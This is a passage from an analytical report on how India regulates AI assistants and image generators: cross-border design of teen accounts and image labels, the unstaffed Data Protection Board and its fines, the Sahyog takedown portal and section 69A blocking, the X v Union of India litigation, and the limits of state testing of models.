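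The FTC is also less independent than it was. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held that the president can remove FTC commissioners at will, according to Simmons & Simmons. A president who wanted to spare an AI company could now put more pressure on the agency, which makes the states' suits more important. The ruling also matters in Europe, because the agreement that lets certified American companies receive Europeans' data relies partly on the FTC's oversight. That agreement is still in force, but noyb plans to challenge it.

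### One account for a fifteen-year-old

Suppose that in June 2027 a provider wants to offer the same teenage account to three fifteen-year-olds: Kabir in Jaipur, Lena in Berlin and Mateo in Sacramento.

The provider could require a parent's consent for Kabir, Lena and Mateo alike. Kabir needs it, and so does Lena if the provider relies on consent, because she is under sixteen. Mateo does not need it under COPPA, so the provider would be turning away some American teenagers for no legal reason. It would probably prefer to set the age by country. The same screen could also use different checks, with DigiLocker for Kabir's mother and the EU's app for Lena.

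Most of the other settings can be identical. Indian law effectively requires the provider to switch off targeted advertising and automatic memory, and the provider can do this for everyone. It can also give all three the AI notice that the EU requires and the breaks and crisis procedure that California requires. Filtering the current conversation for signs of suicidal thoughts should be lawful in India too, but keeping a permanent record of a child's moods would be risky there and difficult to justify in Germany.

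No single policy on retaining deleted chats can satisfy both the Indian Rules and the GDPR. When Kabir deletes a chat, rule 8(3) will require the provider to keep a copy for at least a year. When Lena deletes one, the provider needs a reason under EU law to keep it, and an Indian rule does not count as one. The provider therefore has to store the two countries' data separately, or at least label it by country.

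Parents' access probably has to differ too. In India, Kabir's mother may be able to ask for a summary of his data. In Germany, Lena has data rights of her own, and a parent who consented at sign-up is not clearly entitled to read what she writes about them. The safest common design would let parents in every country control settings but not read conversations, with a separate procedure for Indian requests.

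### One picture of a chemistry teacher

An image generator can more easily work the same way in every jurisdiction. If the chemistry teacher is happy for his pupils to have the lifelike picture of him dancing at a wedding as a joke, and nobody will mistake it for a real event, India allows it with a visible label and an identifier for the tool that made it. The EU requires machine-readable marks, and the voluntary code specifies two kinds. California requires hidden details of the provider, system and time, and the option of a visible label.

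A single file with a small "AI-generated" label, signed metadata containing the necessary details and an invisible watermark should satisfy the rules in all three jurisdictions, provided that the company also offers the detection tool. However, a student in Ohio would then get a label that may not be required there. The label would matter more to a European satirist, because the AI Act lets satirists disclose a deepfake in a way that does not spoil the work. If the provider gave her a version without the visible label, it would have to prevent users in India from choosing it too.

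Refusals are hard to standardise across countries. If a user requests a picture of a teacher that could get him into trouble, and he has not agreed to it, India requires the provider to block it. The provider could also lawfully block it in the EU and the US, where the law generally does not oblige it to make a picture. But if it applied India's test everywhere, it would also refuse some political satire that American and European law permits. To avoid this, a provider would need different filters for different countries, and would have to decide which one applies to an Indian student visiting Paris.

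## Can India enforce these rules?

Indian officials can get a public post removed within hours, but nobody can yet decide a complaint under the DPDP Act. The government had appointed no one to the Data Protection Board, which would decide these complaints, by 14 November 2026, and there was no sign of an appointment by early December. Fines are small for the biggest foreign providers, so the government's main power over them is to block their services and pressure their staff in India. No enforcer can easily see what an assistant tells a user in private.

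### The Data Protection Board

From May 2027 the Board will be able to investigate a data breach or a complaint, summon witnesses, inspect documents and data, and order a company to fix a problem. It cannot seize equipment if that would disrupt the company's daily work, which probably protects a provider's servers. It can drop a case if the company promises to change. Once it has penalised a company at least twice, it can advise the government to block the company's service in India.

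The government has notified these powers and the penalties below, but they are not yet in force.

| Breach | Maximum penalty (rupees) |
|---|---|
| Failing to take reasonable security measures | 250 crore |
| Failing to report a data breach to the Board or the people affected | 200 crore |
| Breaking the duties towards children | 200 crore |
| Breaking the extra duties of a significant data fiduciary | 150 crore |
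| Breaking any other provision | 50 crore |
| A user's breach of her own duties, such as by filing a false complaint | 10,000 |

Training a model on adults' personal data without a lawful ground falls into the "any other provision" row, so the maximum penalty is a fifth of that for failing to secure the same data properly. The Board can impose a penalty only for a significant breach, and must consider how serious it was, how long it lasted and what the company gained.

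MeitY's circular of 6 May, *Appointment to the post of Chairperson and other Members* (2026), started the search for the Board's chairperson and four members. Chaudhary's *India's Data Protection Board* (2026) describes the two committees that choose them. The Cabinet Secretary, India's most senior civil servant, chairs the committee for the chairperson, and MeitY's secretary chairs the one for the members. MeitY issued a second notice about the posts in June, but neither notice produced any appointments.

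Appointments to the Data Protection Board have been delayed before. In September 2023 Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister, said the government would settle them within thirty days, according to IAPP's *India DPDPA rules, Data Protection Board appointees imminent* (2023). He added that breaches in the meantime would "get accumulated" for the Board to deal with later. But the Board will have no power to penalise those breaches, because companies' duties under the Act do not start until May 2027.

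The Board's budget is also small. PAI Platform's *DPDP Rules 2025 + Data Protection Board* (2025), an unofficial summary of the budget papers, puts it at 10 crore rupees for 2026–27. Under the DPDP Rules, the five salaries would take about 2.5 crore of that. The rest has to pay for the investigators and software needed to regulate almost every company in India that handles personal data.

### Complaints to an empty Board

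A court has already sent someone to the Board, which has no members. Parth Sharma asked the Madhya Pradesh High Court to stop Instagram from dropping end-to-end encryption, which keeps messages unreadable to everyone but the sender and recipient. The government's lawyer objected that Sharma should have gone to the Board first. The court agreed and gave him seven days to file his complaint and the Board fifteen days to decide it. Chaudhary points out that without members, the Board can't hold a hearing or sign an order. He suggests that courts let people return to court immediately if the Board fails to act.

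Another problem with the court's order is that even a full Board could not have decided Sharma's case. Section 27, which empowers the Board to hear complaints, does not take effect until May 2027.

Until 14 May 2027, users can claim compensation of up to 5 crore rupees under section 43A of the IT Act. An adjudicating officer, usually the state's IT secretary, hears these claims. The DPDP Act will repeal section 43A on that day. If the Board still has no members by then, users will lose this remedy before the Board can hear their complaints.

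The first complaints might not reach the Board until August 2027, because a provider has up to ninety days to respond first. Data breach reports will start arriving in May. The Board is also supposed to assess consent managers, and a new portal already accepts their applications, according to IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026).

A provider would be unwise to assume that breaches during the vacancy will go unpunished. The Act appears to set no time limit for complaints, so a Board appointed in 2028 could still inquire into something that happened in June 2027.

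### Would the Board be independent?

The government controls who sits on the Board, although the Act describes it as an independent body. Senior officials hold three of the five seats on the committee that selects the chairperson and two of the four on the committee that selects the other members. Appointments last two years and the government can renew them, so a member who wants a second term has a reason to avoid displeasing it. The Board also needs the government's approval to hire staff. Siddiqui (2026) argues in *Is India's Data Protection Board Independent Enough To Protect You?* that creating a regulator by statute does not in itself make it independent.

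Members do have some protection. The government can remove them only on listed grounds, such as insolvency or abuse of their position, and only after giving them a hearing. Appeals go to a tribunal that a retired senior judge normally leads.

Most complaints about AI assistants will be from a user against a private company, and the government may have no interest in the outcome. The risk is greater when MeitY has its own interest, for example if the company is a partner in a national AI programme or has refused to hand over users' chats.

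### What the fines would cost a provider

The largest fine is 250 crore rupees, a little under $30 million. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so it takes in that much in less than an hour. A company that left chats unsecured, hid the leak and broke the rules on children could face fines of 650 crore rupees in total, or about two hours of Alphabet's revenue.

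The fine looks larger when compared with a provider's revenue in India. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go, its cheap Indian subscription, at 399 rupees a month in 2025. At that price, about 520,000 subscribers would pay a total of 250 crore rupees in a year. An Indian start-up with annual revenue of 20 crore would take more than twelve years to bring in that much, though the Board has to keep penalties proportionate.

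India does have one law whose maximum fine rises with a company's size. The Competition Act, which is in force, lets the Competition Commission fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, but only for anti-competitive conduct such as abusing a dominant position.

### Removal notices and the Sahyog portal

Officials remove content much faster than the Board will decide complaints. Most government notices under rule 3(1)(d), which carry the three-hour deadline, now go through Sahyog, a portal run by the home ministry's Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre (I4C). The portal is meant to automate these notices, according to an official answer to the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of Parliament.

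An official enters a post's web address, and the portal passes the notice to the company. The post's author has no part in the process. The Wire reports that the portal's unpublished manual leaves journalists and other creators off its list of "stakeholders".

The published figures measure different things. ThePrint's *No platform’s ever lost safe harbour despite cases of delayed compliance* (2026) covers a parliamentary committee's report from March, and The News Minute's *1 takedown order every 68 seconds* uses data that The Indian Express obtained. Business Today's *India seeks takedown of nearly 3 lakh social media posts* (2026) gives the government's count for the same months.

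| Period | What was counted | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 to October 2025 | Orders through Sahyog to 19 platforms | 2,312 | The News Minute |
| From Sahyog's launch until the March 2026 report | Web addresses that I4C sent to platforms | 141,000 | ThePrint |
| March to July 2026 | Orders to Instagram, Facebook and YouTube | About 195,000 | The News Minute |
| March to July 2026 | Web addresses that officials flagged | 298,000 | Business Today |

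The number of web addresses listed in orders each day probably rose between fourfold and sevenfold. The daily number of orders appears to have risen about two hundredfold, from six to 1,275, but this almost certainly exaggerates the growth. The early orders seem to have listed dozens of addresses each, while the government's total for 2026 works out at fewer than two per order.

The News Minute also reports that Meta has connected its systems to Sahyog so that flagged posts are removed without a separate human review. News On AIR's *Govt debunks article claiming content blocks surged during Delhi protests* (2026) reports that the government's fact-checkers called an article making that claim misleading. But according to Business Today's summary of their rebuttal, the fact-checkers also said that Indians post too much for human moderators to check, which makes automatic removal seem more likely.

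Officials say that most of the content I4C flagged over the past two years involved international fraud, child sexual abuse material and offences against women and children. Users say they have lost posts that supported student protests or criticised the government's fuel policy. Both accounts can be true, but nobody outside the government can work out the proportions unless the notices are published.

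Sahyog is of little use against private chats, which have no public web address, but it works on Grok's public replies on X and on AI-made pictures once somebody posts them.

### Who may send a notice

Before November 2025, fairly junior officials could send these notices. X complained that Sahyog let "millions of police officers" demand removals, according to Sharma (2025). The October 2025 amendment, in force since 15 November, limits the power to officials of at least joint secretary rank, or directors where there is no joint secretary. Police officers must be at least deputy inspectors general and specially authorised. In February 2026, MeitY relaxed the rule slightly by letting each state authorise more than one such officer.

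A more senior official, of secretary rank, must review the notices every month. Given the volume, these reviews are unlikely to be thorough. State governments flagged over 244,000 addresses in five months. The parliamentary committee counted 34 state and territory agencies, so each flagged an average of about 1,400 addresses a month. At two minutes per address, a secretary would need more than a working week to review a month's worth.

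Short deadlines also make forged notices more dangerous. In November 2026, X told the Delhi High Court that an impostor, not the Delhi Police, had sent the takedown notices that reached two digital rights groups (Thapliyal, 2026, *Takedown Notices Sent To IFF, SFLC Were Fake; Complaint Filed Against Impostor*).

### Blocking under section 69A

Section 69A of the IT Act, in force since 2009, gives the central government a stronger power. The government can order an intermediary to block public access to information, and staff who disobey can face up to seven years in prison. The grounds are narrower than those for a rule 3(1)(d) notice. They include national security, public order, relations with other countries and preventing incitement to certain serious crimes, but not defamation or breaches of data protection law.

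The rules under section 69A require a committee to examine each blocking request and give the person who posted the material, if identifiable, a chance to respond. In an emergency, officials can postpone the hearing. They also keep the orders confidential, so a person who never sees an order can't easily challenge it. Verfassungsblog's *Blocked Without Explanation* (2026) describes cases in which X told users only that the ministry had made a legal demand and that X could not say more.

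The ministry issued about 6,000 blocking orders a year until 2023, 12,600 in 2024 and 24,300 in 2025, according to Madhyamam, which cites The Indian Express. Officials attributed much of the rise to AI-generated and manipulated content. Rediff's *More Ministries May Get Online Content Blocking Powers* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the government was considering letting other ministries, including home affairs and defence, issue emergency orders themselves.

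Section 69A fits AI assistants better than the safe harbour rules do. It covers information that a computer has "generated", so the government does not have to show that somebody else wrote an answer. Even if the provider is an originator, the companies that connect Indians to the internet are intermediaries, and the government can order them to block the whole service.

### X Corp v Union of India

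X argues that the government is using Sahyog to avoid the safeguards of section 69A. It says section 79(3)(b) only describes when an intermediary loses its immunity and gives officials no power to order removals. Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal* sets out the argument.

Justice M. Nagaprasanna of the Karnataka High Court dismissed X's petition on 24 September 2025. He called the portal an "instrument of public good" and held that section 79(3)(b) authorised it (Arvind, 2025, *HC junks X plea against portal*). X appealed to a larger bench of the same court.

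On 22 July 2026 the Supreme Court stayed that appeal, along with another case in Karnataka and two in Bombay, while it considers the government's request that it hear all four cases itself. The order (Supreme Court of India, 2026, *Union of India & Anr. Versus Digipub News India Foundation & Ors*) does not stop officials from using Sahyog. In September the Bombay High Court adjourned its two cases indefinitely (Benwal, 2026, *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra*). There is no sign that the Supreme Court has ruled since.

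The government says the Karnataka and Bombay courts have read *Shreya Singhal* in contradictory ways. But The Tech Trace's *SC stays challenges to Section 79(3)(b) content takedown regime* says the two courts considered different rules. Bombay struck down a rule about which content is forbidden, while Karnataka upheld one about how officials get content removed.

X's reading fits the text better, since section 79 as a whole is about immunity. In *Shreya Singhal*, the Supreme Court upheld section 69A partly because of its safeguards, which would mean little if officials could get the same result without following them. The government can reply that a notice only warns the company, which remains free to keep the post up and defend it in court, but this argument gets weaker as more companies remove posts automatically.

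X has resisted joining the portal. The Delhi High Court observed that safe harbour did not entitle X to refuse, according to Scroll. The Gujarat High Court directed X to join, and in August X asked the court to change that direction (LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026)).

### Courts, police and the consumer authority

Courts can order a provider to do almost anything the law supports, including stopping an assistant from repeating a false claim, but their speed varies widely. ANI waited about twenty months for a first ruling on its request for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. But courts have ordered bulk restrictions on synthetic media. According to Meta's transparency report, apparently for the second half of 2025, the company restricted over 22,000 items under court orders about AI-generated content on local politicians, and about 9,000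 on directions from two ministries and I4C.

The police can prosecute people who misuse an assistant, for instance to make sexual images or impersonate someone. But many states are short of cyber investigators, forensic analysts and prosecutors who understand technology, according to Mondaq's summary of the parliamentary committee's report. Police also block pages, but an officer in Gurugram told Outlook Business that two or three new ones appear for every one his force blocks.

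The Central Consumer Protection Authority can order a company to stop an unfair practice and can fine it for misleading advertisements. Its fines are tiny. PhysicsWallah's fine of 5 lakh (500,000) rupees in June 2026 equals about nine minutes of the company's 2024–25 revenue of roughly 2,900 crore rupees. An order to redesign a sign-up screen would matter more to a provider than a fine that small. The authority's power over free assistants is less certain, because the Consumer Protection Act defines a consumer as someone who pays for a service or promises to.

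### Reaching a company abroad

Like the DPDP Act, the IT Act applies abroad, to offences that involve a computer in India. But American courts generally refuse to enforce another country's penalties, so the Board could collect a fine from a foreign provider only if the provider had money, property or staff in India. Google has all three, and OpenAI and Anthropic have opened offices there. A small foreign provider with only a website could ignore the fine until the government blocked its site.

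The authorities can put more immediate pressure on a company through its staff in India. A social media intermediary with more than five million users must appoint a compliance officer who lives in India and can be held personally liable if the company fails in its due diligence. In 2021 police in Uttar Pradesh summoned the head of Twitter India over a video that users had posted. The Karnataka High Court later quashed the summons, but other executives will have noticed it. The compliance officer rule covers X, and therefore the company behind Grok, but probably not a stand-alone assistant.

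The government can also block a service entirely. In June 2020 it used section 69A to block TikTok, which had about 200 million users in India, and 58 other Chinese apps. Google and Apple then removed TikTok from their Indian app stores. More recently, the government blocked 50 streaming platforms in two years for obscene content and other violations, according to Open's *Govt Blocks 50 OTT Platforms in Crackdown on Obscene Content, Tells Parliament*. A determined user can get round a block with a VPN, and the government cannot recall an open model that people have already downloaded.

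India blocked TikTok during a border conflict with China. Blocking ChatGPT would be far harder politically, because it would anger tens of millions of Indians, damage businesses that have built on OpenAI's models and start a dispute with the United States. An outright ban therefore seems unlikely except in a serious crisis. Slower pressure is more plausible, since a company with hundreds of millions of Indian users will usually give way on small matters to protect its larger interests.

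Politicians sometimes apply this pressure without any legal power behind it. After Facebook briefly removed a video by Narendra Modi in 2026, a parliamentary committee gave Mark Zuckerberg three days to apologise and raised the possibility of Meta losing its safe harbour, according to NDTV. Bar & Bench's *The Meta episode* explains that a committee has no power to withdraw safe harbour.

### Can the state test a model?

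MeitY can test some of an assistant's behaviour with an ordinary account. An official can ask for a realistic video of a minister announcing a bank closure, in Tamil as well as English, and see whether the assistant refuses. But if a filter fails once in 1,000 attempts, 300 attempts have only about a 26% chance of revealing a failure, and the official would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance. The provider may also change the model the next day, so the results may no longer apply.

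An outsider can't check compliance with most data protection duties this way. The chat window doesn't show whether the provider erased Farida's migraine note, trained a model on her conversation or kept a profile of Kabir's moods. The Board will have to demand records and will need staff who understand them. From May 2027 it will at least receive the main findings of yearly audits from any significant data fiduciary, but the fiduciary will choose and pay the auditor.

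The government announced an AI Safety Institute in January 2025 to build this kind of expertise. MeitY set it up as a hub that divides work among universities and other partners. The ministry does not appear to have published a staff count. The institute belongs to the "Safe and Trusted AI" part of the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme. The mission's original five-year plan gave that part 20.46 crore rupees out of about 10,372 crore, or 0.2%. Britain's AI Security Institute has around £66 million a year, well over a hundred times that part's average yearly budget.

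The programme has funded 13 projects on subjects such as deepfake detection, machine unlearning, bias and security testing. One examines gender bias in language models that give farming advice, which is useful because foreign laboratories are unlikely to study it. The grants fund research, not inspections of ChatGPT or Gemini. No law in force entitles the institute to see a provider's model, training data or internal tests, so it depends on companies to cooperate.

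### Does India enforce speech rules better than data rules?

The evidence is mixed on whether India enforces its speech rules strongly and its data rules weakly, although the 298,000 flagged addresses and the empty Board suggest that it does.

The home ministry told the parliamentary committee that it had never taken action against an intermediary for failing to comply, according to ThePrint. When a company is late, I4C contacts its representative and calls a meeting. The committee wants audits and penalties, and another committee has proposed fines and suspension for platforms that ignore removal orders, according to Fox Mandal. Neither proposal would be necessary if the current threat of punishment always worked, but officials may also have punished nobody because most companies obey.

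The system does much less for ordinary victims, such as the chemistry teacher, than for officials such as a joint secretary. Between April 2024 and May 2025, X acted on 40 of the 280 complaints of abuse and harassment it received from Indian users, and on 83 of 355 complaints about sensitive adult content. Some of the remaining complaints may have been unfounded.

India's removals were not especially numerous by international standards either, at least before the deadline fell to three hours. The News Minute reports that Meta restricted more than 41,000 items in India in the second half of 2025, compared with over 23 million in Indonesia.

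The Competition Commission fined Meta 213 crore rupees in November 2024 over a WhatsApp privacy policy that made users accept wider data sharing. An appeal tribunal upheld the fine a year later but lifted a five-year ban on sharing the data for advertising. The fine is close to the DPDP Act's maximum penalty, and an established regulator with staff and a budget imposed it.

The speech rules are also easier to enforce, for reasons that have little to do with political will. Anyone can see an unlawful post, and a company can delete it in seconds. The Board would need months, experts and access to a company's systems to show that it trained on a user's chats without consent. Even a well-run Board would therefore produce fewer results than Sahyog. Nobody can fairly judge India's enforcement of the DPDP Act until companies' duties begin and the Board has members.
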